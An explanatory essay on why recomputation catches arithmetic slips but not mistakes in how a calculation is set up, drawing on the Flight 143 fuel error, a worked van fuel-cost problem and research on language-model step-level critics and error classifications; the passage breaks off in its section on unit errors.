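# Errors That Survive Recomputation: Correct Checks of a Wrongly Set-Up Calculation

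## From a problem in words to a number, and how the number is checked

A calculation that starts from a situation in words has two parts, the set-up and the execution. In the set-up, someone decides which quantities matter, what units they are in, how they relate to one another and what needs to be calculated. The execution is the arithmetic, algebra or program run that turns the set-up into an answer. Recomputation means executing the same set-up again and comparing the results. A mistake in the set-up is hard to find this way because the second run gives the same wrong number. Engineers and accountants knew about this problem long before computers. It matters for artificial intelligence because language models now do much of the checking of calculations and programs that other language models write.

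### Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel in the air. The captain glided it to a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, where passengers and crew got off safely. The fuel gauges had been blank since before departure. Under the airline's own rules that should have kept the aircraft on the ground, but the crew and the mechanics worked out the fuel load by hand. Lockwood (1985), in the *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, called it simplistic to blame the accident on a metric mix-up, and also found fault with the airline's manuals, training, spare parts and internal communication. The calculation was only one part of what went wrong, but the inquiry reconstructed it almost number by number.

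When the gauges fail, mechanics measure the fuel with drip sticks, calibrated rods that they pull down from under the wing to read the depth in each tank. In Montreal the sticks read 62 and 64 centimetres. According to a table on board, these depths corresponded to 3,758 and 3,924 litres, or 7,682 litres in all. The flight plan required at least 22,300 kilograms. To convert litres to kilograms, the crew needed the weight of one litre of fuel, so they asked the fueller, who gave them 1.77.

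The factor 1.77 was right for most of the fleet. Canadian fuellers sold fuel by the litre, Air Canada's older aircraft measured it in pounds, and a litre of jet fuel weighs about 1.77 pounds. The 767, which was new to the airline, used kilograms. The Board of Inquiry put the factor for kilograms at about 0.8 in *The Factual Circumstances of the Accident* (1985). It seems nobody had told the fuellers to supply a different figure for the 767. The figure also came without a unit and was misleadingly called "specific gravity", which properly means the density of a liquid relative to water. The specific gravity of jet fuel is also about 0.8, and the airline's flight manual listed that value.

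Lockwood set out how the crew probably reached their figure, and what they should have done:

| Step | As the crew did it | Correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board, by volume | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Fuel on board, by weight | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken for kilograms | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Weight to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Volume to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 litres | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 litres |

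At the fueller's suggestion they rounded up to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the flight needed. The whole calculation comes down to one line, in which *d* stands for the weight of a litre:

litres to load = 22,300 ÷ *d* − 7,682

The line gives the crew's answer when *d* is 1.77 and the right answer when only *d* is changed, to 1.77 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.80. The fuel in the tanks did weigh 13,597 pounds, but somebody read that figure as kilograms and subtracted it from a number that was in kilograms. In effect, the crew fuelled the aircraft to 22,300 pounds rather than 22,300 kilograms.

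Several people looked at these calculations before take-off. The testimony conflicts on who did what, but First Officer Quintal said he did the multiplication, and Captain Pearson went over the longhand figures with his Jeppesen computer, a circular slide rule that pilots carry. Pearson told the others that their calculations "look mathematically correct", and the arithmetic was indeed right. An avionics technician, Ouellet, came closest to finding the error. He thought the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he did not have the exact figure, ran out of paper, and left the calculation to his colleagues.

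Pearson also asked for a second measurement at Ottawa, as a check. The mechanics there found 11,430 litres, the fueller supplied a factor of 1.78, and multiplying the two on the slide rule gave a little over 20,000. This was again in pounds, equal to a little over 9,200 kilograms. The figure matched the Montreal total less the fuel burned on the way, as the crew expected, so they accepted it. The check confirmed the wrong amount because it used a fresh tank reading and a second fueller but the same conversion from litres to weight.

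That same morning, before the aircraft left Edmonton for Montreal, other people had done the conversion correctly. The fueller there, Wood, routinely worked it out himself to know how much fuel was left in his truck, and the captain on that leg knew from experience that the factor should be around 0.8. They differed from the crew in Montreal in knowing which conversion factor to use, not in their skill at multiplication.

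According to the Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* (1985), Air Canada afterwards issued charts that convert a stick reading directly into kilograms and removed the words "specific gravity" from the fuel slip. It also had flight crew and mechanics separately read the inclinometers, which show how far the aircraft is tilted, and work out the weight of the fuel from the charts. The two groups then compared their findings, with a check for gross errors. The new charts were probably the more important change, because two people working separately from the same faulty chart will still agree.

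### The stages of a calculation

The fuel calculation for Flight 143 shows the stages of any such calculation. The solver reads the quantities (7,682 litres on board, 22,300 kilograms required) and fixes the units. The solver then chooses a relation or formula. Here, the weight of fuel to add is the required weight minus the weight on board, and weight is volume times weight per litre. Next, the solver does the arithmetic. Finally, somebody has to interpret the result, 4,916, as the number of litres to pump.

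In practice people move back and forth between these stages, and often discover that they need a quantity only after they have picked a formula. The Montreal crew had the right quantities, the right relation and sound arithmetic, but they got a unit wrong. Pearson used his slide rule to check the execution, and however carefully he did so, he could not have found that a figure was in pounds when it should have been in kilograms.

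A smaller problem has all the same stages and needs no aircraft:

> A van uses 8 litres of fuel per 100 km. It drives 150 miles to a depot, then returns empty by the same road, using 25% less fuel than on the way out. Fuel costs £1.50 a litre. What does the fuel for the trip cost?

The quantities are the consumption on the way out, the distance, the saving on the way back and the price. "By the same road" adds a fifth, the return distance, which is also 150 miles. Because the distances are equal, the result is the same whether the 25% applies to the fuel per kilometre or to the fuel for the whole leg.

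The units clash, because consumption is per kilometre and the distance is in miles. A mile is 1.609344 km, so each leg is 241.4 km. For the relation, the fuel for the outward leg is 8 litres for every 100 km, the return takes three quarters of that, and the cost is the price times the sum of the two. The execution runs:

- outward: 241.4 ÷ 100 × 8 = 19.31 litres
- return: 19.31 × 0.75 = 14.48 litres
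- both legs: 33.80 litres
- cost: 33.80 × £1.50 = £50.69

Adding 19.31 and 14.48 gives 33.79, not 33.80, and multiplying 33.80 by £1.50 gives £50.70, not £50.69. These differences arise because the lines show rounded figures, but the calculation uses the unrounded ones (33.796 litres, £50.694) to the end. The interpretation is that £50.69 is the price of the fuel for both legs, which is what "the trip" means here. A solver can get the relation, a quantity, a unit or the formula wrong and still do every sum correctly.

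### Critics that read a solution step by step

A language model given a question like the one about the van usually writes out its working before it answers, with one line converting the miles, another calculating the outward fuel, and so on to the cost. This text is a step-by-step solution, and the number at the end is the candidate answer. A step-level critic is a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the solution, that reads the problem and the solution and judges each step right or wrong.

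*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well critics do this job. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each, and a critic has to find that step or report that there is none. One problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of 152. A critic built on QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model of that year, tried the rule on 30°, got two values of opposite sign, and marked the step as the first error. The formula was wrong but the arithmetic was right, so critics can find more than slips in calculation. It helped that the solution stated its rule in full, because the critic could then try it on a number.

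The test stops at the earliest error because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong value, which makes it unclear whether to call them right or wrong. On Flight 143, for example, the crew correctly subtracted 13,597 from 22,300 to get 8,703, but the 13,597 was already wrong because of an earlier error.

Checking the final answer is not enough either, because bad reasoning can still produce the right number. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to the school exercises and 51.8% of those to the hardest set of Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

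A critic can do its arithmetic in words, or it can write a short program and have a computer run it. For the van one line of code is enough:

`150 * 1.609344 / 100 * 8 * 1.75 * 1.50`

The computer multiplies correctly and returns 50.694336. But the line it runs already contains the whole set-up, which the critic either worked out from the problem or copied from the solution under review.

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that runs code. One model breaks the solution into an ordered list of claims. A second model checks them in order, using SymPy (a program for symbolic algebra), Z3 (which tests whether a set of constraints can hold together) or plain Python when a claim needs exact computation. Checking stops at the first claim that fails, and a third model reworks the solution from that point. Some of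 the claims come from the question rather than the working. One example is the claim that the solver has found *all* the roots of an equation, which can't be confirmed by substituting the roots already found. Across five sets of hard problems and four models, the method averaged 63.8% accuracy, against 50.3% for the best rival method in the comparison. Zou and colleagues also prove that a solution that passes every check is correct and complete, provided that the claims cover everything that matters and each check is reliable. The first condition is hard to meet, because a list of claims drawn mainly from the solution may omit whatever the solution left out.

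Other designs differ in how they judge each step. The verifier in *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) checks whether the step achieves its stated goal and whether its reasoning holds, and keeps any scripts it writes along the way. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) adds a third verdict, "open", to right and wrong. A step stays open until the critic has confirmed everything the step relies on.

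People who oversee AI systems rely on such critics because they cannot read everything themselves and cannot always judge what they do read. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a weaker supervisor, human or machine, can reliably supervise a stronger system. Training by human ratings is limited by the raters' ability to spot mistakes, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics to help the raters by pointing out faults in code. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak model can criticise an answer more easily than it can produce the right one or judge it, and reports that a stronger model improved its answers after reading such criticism, as long as the criticism was good.

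Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the output of coding systems quickly outgrows what people can review thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every code change submitted inside OpenAI, and that the reviewer and the code's writer were both part of the same Codex model. Such a reviewer may well misread a task the same way the writer did.

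It is uncertain how much this relieves human reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the flow of changes. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be the first to turn to AI review. The study also found that human reviewers were moving from line-by-line reading towards questions of design and intent, including whether the code does what somebody wanted.

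## Set-up errors and execution errors

A set-up error is a set-up that does not match the problem as stated, whether or not the arithmetic that follows is right. An execution error is a slip in carrying out a set-up, even one that is already wrong. Suppose a solver reads the van's 150 miles as 150 kilometres. The outward leg then takes 12 litres, the return takes 9, and 21 litres at £1.50 cost £31.50. The arithmetic is right, but the set-up error makes the answer £19.19 too low. Another solver converts the miles correctly and reaches 33.80 litres, but makes an execution error when multiplying by £1.50 and gets £55.70 instead of £50.70.

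Let *x* be the text of the problem and *m* the set-up that a solver takes from it, including what the solver thinks the question is. Let *E*(*m*) be the number obtained by executing *m* without a slip, and *a* the candidate answer. A solution is free of both kinds of error when *m* matches *x* and *a* = *E*(*m*). Recomputation tests only whether *a* = *E*(*m*), not whether *m* matches *x*.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, made much the same distinction so they could test set-up and execution separately. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To test set-up, they asked for the expression, 12 × (50/60), without its value. To test execution, they supplied the expression and asked for its value. Without written working, small open models were better at forming expressions than at evaluating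 them. Letting the models write out their steps mainly improved execution, raising average accuracy by about 59 percentage points on evaluating expressions and about 18 on forming them.

Cheng and colleagues also replaced the internal state of one of these models at one layer, while it was working on a problem that called for 5 + 3, with a state taken from a subtraction problem. The model answered 2, which is the correct result for 5 − 3, although the problem called for addition.

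### Why a correct recomputation passes a wrong set-up

The case against recomputation as a test of the set-up rests on three premises:

1. The checker takes *m* as given.
2. The checker executes *m* correctly.
3. The verdict depends only on whether the result agrees with the candidate answer.

Any candidate answer equal to *E*(*m*) therefore passes, however badly *m* fits the problem. Such a checker cannot distinguish the van problem from one in which the depot is 150 kilometres away, where `150 / 100 * 8 * 1.75 * 1.50` is the right line and £31.50 is the right answer. It has the same line and answer in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. A faster computer or a stronger model would not help, because the two cases differ only in *x*, which the checker does not use.

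The argument is valid, but its premises do not hold for every real checker. A critic can usually see the problem and may reread it. The critic that tried a false cosine rule on an angle of 30° did not take the formula as given. Critics like these can find set-up errors, but only by doing something other than recomputation. Experiments are needed to measure how often they do this.

Checkers also make slips. A slip makes the checker's result disagree with the original, and someone who investigates may then notice that the distance was in miles. Finding the set-up error this way is luck, because the same slip would have caused a disagreement even if the set-up had been correct.

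The premise about agreement fails when a wrong set-up produces a visible sign of error, such as a negative number of litres or a program that stops because it has to divide by zero. A checker who looks at the number, as well as comparing it, then has a reason to go back to the problem. But many wrong set-ups give ordinary-looking numbers, such as the 4,916 litres that did not seem odd to the crew of Flight 143.

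A solution can also contain both kinds of error. For example, a solver might forget to convert the miles and then write £35.10 where the set-up gives £31.50. Recomputation reveals the execution error but not the missing conversion. If the solver corrects only the arithmetic, the new answer of £31.50 passes the check. It is still wrong, but it is harder to doubt because it is now consistent with the set-up.

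### What a pass is worth

Suppose that of 100 solutions, 70 are right, 10 contain an execution error and 20 contain a set-up error, with none containing both. A perfect recomputation rejects the 10 with execution errors and passes the other 90. A solution that passes has a 78% chance of being right (70 out of 90), up from 70% before the check. All the wrong solutions that remain contain set-up errors, compared with two thirds of the wrong solutions before the check.

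In general, if *r* solutions are right and *s* contain set-up errors, the share of right answers among those that pass is *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*). This share does not depend on the number of execution errors, so running the check again leaves it at 78%.

The gain shrinks as solvers get better at arithmetic. Suppose the same solver does all its arithmetic by running code, without error. The 10 execution errors become right answers, so 80 of the 100 answers are right before anyone checks them. Recomputation then passes all 100, including the 20 wrong ones, so a pass no longer helps tell right answers from wrong ones. Somebody who remembers how useful the check was with an older solver that made more arithmetic errors will trust it too much.

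A check of the set-up that finds only half of the set-up errors and misses every execution error also removes 10 solutions, leaving 70 right out of 90. Using it together with recomputation leaves 70 right out of 80, or 87.5%, because the two checks remove different errors.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the real mix of set-up and execution errors depends heavily on the problems and the solver. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) attributed roughly 80% of three models' failures on problems told as stories to formulation, the step from the narrative to the mathematics.

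### Cases near the boundary

One practical test, based on the definitions, is to have a careful second person who has not seen the problem work from the solver's exact set-up. If that person reaches a different number, the solver made an execution error. If they reach the same number and it is wrong for the problem, the error is in the set-up.

A forgotten unit conversion is usually a set-up error. The second person gets 150 and 8 and cannot know that one goes with miles and the other with kilometres. But if the solver wrote "convert the distance to kilometres" and then failed to do it, the set-up included the conversion and the omission was an execution error.

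The result of a recomputation therefore depends on how much of the solver's work the checker receives. On Flight 143, a checker asked for the weight of 7,682 litres of jet fuel in kilograms might have looked up the right factor, but one handed 7,682 × 1.77 could only have found 13,597 again. Recomputation can catch more when the checker starts from a less detailed description of the calculation, though a checker who starts from only the problem text is no longer recomputing.

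A miscopied digit can be a set-up error or an execution error, depending on where the solver copied it from. If the solver reads 150 miles in the problem and writes 105, the set-up contains a wrong quantity, and repeating the sum gives the same wrong cost, £35.49. If the solver writes 150 at first and 105 two lines later, the second person will use 150 and discover the slip. *MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025), a collection of about 4,000 graded solutions by six university students, contains a real case. A problem says that Peter averaged 78 on four tests and asks what he needs on the fifth for an average of 80. The student wrote 80 × 5 − 70 × 4 = 120. The equation is true, but with 78 in place of 70, the answer is 88.

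"Matches the problem as stated" is harder to apply when the problem is ambiguous, because the text then states more than one problem. If the van had come home by a longer road, "25% less fuel" would have given different costs depending on whether it meant per kilometre or for the whole leg. It seems fairest to say that a set-up matching any reasonable reading contains no error, though a solver who notices the choice should mention it. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of faulty mathematics questions and answers, similarly counts wording with several plausible meanings as a fault of the question.

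Finally, two mistakes in a set-up can cancel. A solver might have the van empty on the way out and loaded on the way back. The outward leg then comes to 14.48 litres instead of 19.31 and the return to 19.31 instead of 14.48, so the total is unchanged and the answer, £50.69, is right. This is still a set-up error by the definition, but recomputation does no harm by passing it, since a false acceptance requires a wrong answer. The error can still do harm if somebody uses the intermediate figures, for example to decide how much fuel the van needs to reach the depot.

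### Where published schemes draw the line

Researchers who classify the mistakes of students or language models seldom use exactly this boundary. Liang and colleagues count an error as a logic error if the first equation the solver formulates is wrong, and as a computational error if that equation is right but the solver later goes wrong in the arithmetic or in substituting numbers. Their third class, expression errors, covers answers that are incomplete or poorly expressed although the method and calculations are right. Hsu and colleagues use five classes, and their calculation errors include mistakes in unit conversion as well as in arithmetic and in solving equations.

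The table applies these rules to a few mistakes.

| Mistake | Liang and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | Set-up or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles used as kilometres | Logic or computational, depending on how the solver wrote it down | Calculation | Set-up |
| 78 in the problem copied as 70 | Logic or computational, for the same reason | Careless | Set-up |
| Total sales given when the problem asks for the hourly average | Expression | Incomplete answer | Set-up, if the solver took the total to be what was wanted |
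| (825 − 750) ÷ 5 = 25 | Computational | Calculation | Execution |

The uncertain entries come from Liang and colleagues' rule about the first equation. Under this rule, a solver who begins with 150 ÷ 100 × 8 has formulated a wrong equation, while one who begins with "fuel = distance × consumption" has formulated a right one and then substituted a wrong number. The two solutions therefore fall into different classes, even though they share the same misunderstanding and give the same price for the fuel. Both pass recomputation from the substituted numbers.

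Other schemes divide the same ground differently again:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave unit conversion a class of its own, and another to values that do not agree with the information in the problem.
- Cheng and colleagues counted the step from 50 minutes to 50/60 of an hour as part of forming the expression.
- Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted one model's failures into 21 classes. They put wrong values substituted into a suitable formula under reasoning errors, and misread conditions under errors of understanding.
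- *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) defines a calculation error as incorrect manipulation "despite an otherwise correct setup", which leaves no obvious place for a slip made after a wrong set-up.

People can apply either scheme's rule consistently once they have it in writing. Hsu and colleagues' three graders agreed well on the classes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Liang and colleagues' annotators agreed about as well on a similar measure. The schemes serve different purposes, and a teacher may reasonably want to treat a forgotten conversion like a slip in long division, since a short reminder may be enough for both.

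These differences affect how well such counts estimate the number of errors that would survive recomputation. Liang and colleagues class wrong substitutions as computational errors, although many would survive, and their logic class includes some answers that recomputation would catch. They label only the earliest error in an answer, so an answer with a wrong equation that later evaluates 5 + 5 + 2 as 10 counts as a logic error, although anyone who repeated the addition would reject it.

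### Valid and sound arguments

Philosophers draw a seemingly similar distinction between validity and soundness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. A miscopied number acts as a false premise, so it roughly makes a calculation unsound, while recomputation tests whether the calculation is valid. But the comparison between set-up errors and unsoundness fails in two ways.

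Soundness depends on whether the premises are true of the world, whereas a set-up has to match the text of the problem. If a problem gives a van's fuel use as 8 litres per 100 km but the real van burns more, a calculation that starts from 8 has a false premise and is unsound. It contains no set-up error, because it uses the figure given in the problem.

A solver can also write down nothing false and still answer the wrong question. In another of Hsu and colleagues' problems, two trains of equal length run in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h. The faster one takes 144 seconds to pass the slower, and the student has to find the length of each train. The student subtracted the speeds, converted the difference to metres per second, multiplied by 144 and got 400 metres. The faster train does gain 400 metres on the slower one, but it has to gain the combined length of both trains to pass, so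 each is 200 metres long. The graders marked the last equation, 100/36 × 144 = 400, as the error even though it is true. A logician could restore the comparison by adding the false premise that the distance gained equals the length of one train. The student never wrote that premise down, so someone checking the written lines one by one would not find it.

Writers on AI use the words more loosely. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains validity as whether the written reasoning is sound, and gives checking the arithmetic as an example of a good test. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, comes closer to the distinction here by separating a step's validity from its groundedness, which is whether the step is true according to the question. A step that changes the question's 150 miles to 150 kilometres is ungrounded. The choice of a formula is harder to classify, since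 a question seldom says which one to use.

### Verification and validation in engineering

Engineers who simulate physical systems on computers have argued for decades over a related pair of terms, verification and validation. Writing about computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing gases and liquids, Roache (1998) describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations" in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*. He credits the wording to Boehm and Blottner. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* attributes the software version to Barry Boehm in 1984: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

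Roache's example is a program that treats air as incompressible. A user who applied it to a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20 would get results that disagree badly with experiment, even though the program was not at fault. Roache also listed five places where errors can enter when someone tests such a program: the code, its instructions, the set-up of the problem, the benchmark case and the interpretation of the results. Verifying the code removes errors in the code and, if done thoroughly, in the instructions. Errors in the other three places can recur with every new use. Recomputation has the same limit, which Roache found even in programs tested far more rigorously than by running them twice.

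Verification in this sense requires more than recomputation. A flow simulation divides space into a grid, and the coarseness of the grid introduces an error. Running the program again on the same grid reproduces that error. Engineers therefore rerun it on progressively finer grids and check whether the error shrinks at the mathematically predicted rate. Roache suggested the word "confirmation" for independent calculations run by someone other than the program's author.

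Validation differs from checking a set-up. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, describe validation as comparison with experimental data and warn that several errors can cancel and make a solution look validated. A wind tunnel provides a result that does not depend on the equations in the program. Someone checking the cost of the van's fuel before the trip has only the text of the problem to check against.

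The closest engineering term is probably "qualification", which Oberkampf and Trucano mention but leave aside. The Society for Computer Simulation used it for judging whether a conceptual model (the equations and data that describe a system) is adequate, and distinguished that model from the computer program that implements it. But qualification compares the model with reality rather than with a written task.

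Software developers commonly use the standard definitions of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, in which verification instead means checking that the product of one phase of development meets the requirements set by the phase before. If the problem text is the requirement and the set-up is the product, then comparing *m* with *x* is verification. A software engineer who reports that a calculation has passed verification may therefore mean that someone compared the set-up with the task, while a fluid dynamicist who uses the same word is talking only about the solution of the equations.

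## Four kinds of set-up error: relation, quantity, unit and formula

Before doing any arithmetic on the van problem, a solver has to decide how the fuel for the return trip compares with the fuel for the outward trip, what the 150 miles measures, which unit to use for distance, and how to calculate fuel from distance. The table shows the correct calculation and four wrong ones, each with one of these decisions wrong and the other three right. As before, figures are rounded only for display.

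| Set-up | Outward leg, litres | Return leg, litres | Both legs, litres | Cost at £1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 241.4 ÷ 100 × 8 = 19.31 | 19.31 × 0.75 = 14.48 | 33.80 | £50.69 |
| Wrong relation: "25% less" read as "25% of" | 241.4 ÷ 100 × 8 = 19.31 | 19.31 × 0.25 = 4.83 | 24.14 | £36.21 |
| Misread quantity: 150 miles taken as the round trip | 120.7 ÷ 100 × 8 = 9.66 | 9.66 × 0.75 = 7.24 | 16.90 | £25.35 |
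| Wrong unit: 150 miles used as 150 km | 150 ÷ 100 × 8 = 12 | 12 × 0.75 = 9 | 21 | £31.50 |
| Misapplied formula: distance divided by 8 | 241.4 ÷ 8 = 30.18 | 30.18 × 0.75 = 22.63 | 52.81 | £79.21 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, so recomputation confirms all five costs. The wrong costs range from half to about one and a half times the correct one, and all would look plausible on a fuel receipt.

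Teachers have long sorted pupils' mistakes in a similar way. Ellerton and Clements (1992) describe a scheme by Newman, who held that a pupil has to read a problem, comprehend it, choose a mathematical strategy, apply the skills it needs, and write the answer in an acceptable form. The first three steps belong to the set-up and the fourth is execution. Roughly speaking, pupils get quantities and units wrong when they read or comprehend the problem, and relations and formulas wrong when they choose a strategy.

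### Wrong relation

A relation is the way the text connects two quantities, in phrases such as "twice as many", "5 cents less" or "a quarter of". The solver has a wrong relation after connecting the right quantities in the wrong way. Someone who reads "25% less" as "25% of" multiplies the van's outward fuel by 0.25 for the return leg, when the factor should be 0.75. As a line of code, the calculation is

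`150 * 1.609344 / 100 * 8 * 1.25 * 1.50`

and the computer returns 36.21024. The 1.25 correctly adds one full leg and a quarter of a leg, so it fits the misreading perfectly.

The wording of a problem can lead people to make this kind of error. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems*, people expect "more than" to mean addition and "less than" to mean subtraction. In one problem, petrol costs $1.13 a gallon at ARCO, which is 5 cents less than at Chevron, and the question is what 5 gallons cost at Chevron. The answer is 5 × $1.18 = $5.90, but a solver who sees "less" and subtracts gets 5 × $1.08 = $5.40. College students were 16 times more likely to make an error with this wording than with a version that described Chevron's price as "5 cents more".

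Putting a problem into words can also make it easier. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) found in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* that beginners in algebra did better on simple story problems than on the equivalent equations, contrary to what teachers and researchers in mathematics education believed.

In the best-known research on wrong relations, Clement, Lochhead and Monk (1981) asked 150 calculus-level students to write an equation for the statement that a university has six times as many students as professors, with *S* for the number of students and *P* for the number of professors. The right equation is *S* = 6*P*. *A Process-Oriented Preference in the Writing of Algebraic Equations* (Thomas, 1994) reports that 37% of the students answered incorrectly, and that two thirds of those wrote 6*S* = *P*. Roughly a quarter of the whole group therefore made this mistake, which researchers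 call the reversal error. A second group consisted of 47 algebra students from outside the sciences, and 57% of them answered incorrectly.

Someone who calculates with the reversed equation gets wrong numbers from correct arithmetic. If the university has 120 professors, the equation gives 120 ÷ 6 = 20 students, when there should be 720.

Clement, Lochhead and Monk proposed two causes, and Clement's *Algebra word problem solutions* (1982) examined the thinking behind the error further. One proposed cause is word order matching, in which the student turns the sentence into symbols from left to right. "Six times as many students" becomes 6*S*, "as" becomes the equals sign, and "professors" becomes *P*. The other is static comparison, in which the student correctly pictures six students for every professor and writes this as 6*S* = *P*. The letter *S* is then a label for a student, like the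 "km" in "6 km", and the equals sign means something like "goes with".

A student who makes a static comparison has understood the situation and would probably say at once that there are more students than professors. They go wrong only when they write the equation. A student who matches word order may never have pictured the university.

Soneira, Bansilal and Govender (2021), in *Insights into the reversal error*, tested both explanations on 211 Spanish and 79 South African students training to be primary school teachers. To test word order matching, they varied the wording. Translating "There are six times as many workers as managers" from left to right gives the wrong equation, while translating "the number of workers is six times the number of managers" the same way gives the right one. To test static comparison, they varied what the sentence compared. It is easy to picture six workers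 beside one manager, and possible to picture glasses of water beside a glass of lemon juice, but very hard to picture one density beside another. If students reverse equations because they write down what they picture, they should do it most often with workers and least often with densities.

Word order explained some reversals in both countries, but static comparison explained reversals only in Spain. Nearly all the Spanish students' errors were reversals. The South African students rarely reversed an equation and did better overall, though some wrote equations that made no sense in the situation. Soneira and colleagues suggest that the two countries may teach equations differently. The same wrong equation can apparently have different causes in different groups, so a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

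The way a problem presents a relation also affects how often students reverse it. Thomas gave a set of translation questions to 75 pupils at a selective secondary school and 128 university students who were training to teach. Thirteen of the university students reversed the equation for "*m* is 5 times *n*", but 51 did so for a statement about a band that makes four times as many singles as albums. Among the school pupils, the number rose from 6 to 32. In the simplest addition questions, such as "*y* is equal to *x* plus four", nobody clearly reversed the relation. Thomas also found that many students liked to write the operation on the left and the result on the right, as in 4*q* = *z*, and attributed this to years of arithmetic in which the answer comes last.

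Wollman (1983), in *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation*, ran six studies of the reversal error and estimated that at least one college student in three is likely to make it. The main sources included haste, failing to base the equation on meaning, and not thinking to check the equation. Trying the equation on a university with 10 professors and 60 students would have exposed the error, since 6 × 60 is not 10. This check differs from recomputation because the 10 and the 60 come from the sentence, not the equation.

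Professional translators also misread relations. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026), translators put 250 English school word problems into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. A second translator reviewed each translation, but in-house checkers still had to rework from 4% of the problems in Saudi Arabic to 49.6% in Modern Standard Arabic. Most of the corrections were needed because the translators had misunderstood English expressions for mathematical relationships.

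Abo Mokh and colleagues then gave the problems to eleven language models. In one problem, a shop sells glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price, and a customer wants 16. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 cost $64. Working in Emirati Arabic, one model correctly found that 60% of $5 is $3, but then calculated 16 × 5 + 15 × 3 = 80 + 45 = 125. The arithmetic is right, but the total covers 31 glasses because the model added the lower price for every glass after the first to the full price for all 16.

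### Misread quantity

A misread quantity is either a wrong number from the problem or a right number that the solver attaches to the wrong thing. In the van problem the text gives 150 miles as the distance to the depot. A solver who takes it as the distance for the whole trip halves it to get 75 miles for each leg. The line

`75 * 1.609344 / 100 * 8 * 1.75 * 1.50`

returns 25.347168. That is exactly half the correct figure, because the cost is proportional to the distance.

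This tends to happen when the solver remembers a number but not the words around it, or when a problem contains several similar quantities. In another of the Emirati problems, Hamdan does half as much laundry as Tulin, Tulin does four times as much as Rabia, and Tulin does 400 pounds. The question is how much more Hamdan does than Rabia. Hamdan does 200 pounds and Rabia 100, so the answer is 100. One model correctly worked out Rabia's 100 pounds but subtracted it from Tulin's 400 instead of Hamdan's 200, and answered 300.

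A word problem contains a few numbers, whereas a medical record may contain dozens, including several measurements of the same thing on different days. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied calculations from such records using MedCalc-Bench, a collection of questions about patients that doctors would normally answer with one of 55 standard calculators, such as those for kidney function or stroke risk. They removed 108 faulty cases, which left 940. A language model then compared each answer with a reference solution and separately graded the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final result.

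One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. When it wrote out its reasoning step by step, the judge recorded 301 cases of a wrong value, such as using yesterday's blood test instead of today's, and 308 cases of a missing value, where the model calculated without something the formula needed. A single answer could contain both errors.

Missing values are particularly hard to find by checking a solution line by line, because there is no line to mark as wrong. If a solver forgets the van's return trip, the calculation is 19.31 × £1.50 = £28.97, and every number in it is correct.

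The judge's counts of wrong values are approximate. Wang and colleagues had medical experts grade a sample of 46 answers. The judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time on whether the values were right and 90% of the time on whether the formula was right. Two experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on both questions, so some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous notes.

### Wrong unit

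In a unit error, the solver uses the right number for the right quantity but gives it the wrong unit. When the solver treats the van's 150 miles as 150 kilometres, the calculated cost is £31.50, about 62% of the correct cost, because a kilometre is about 62% of a mile.

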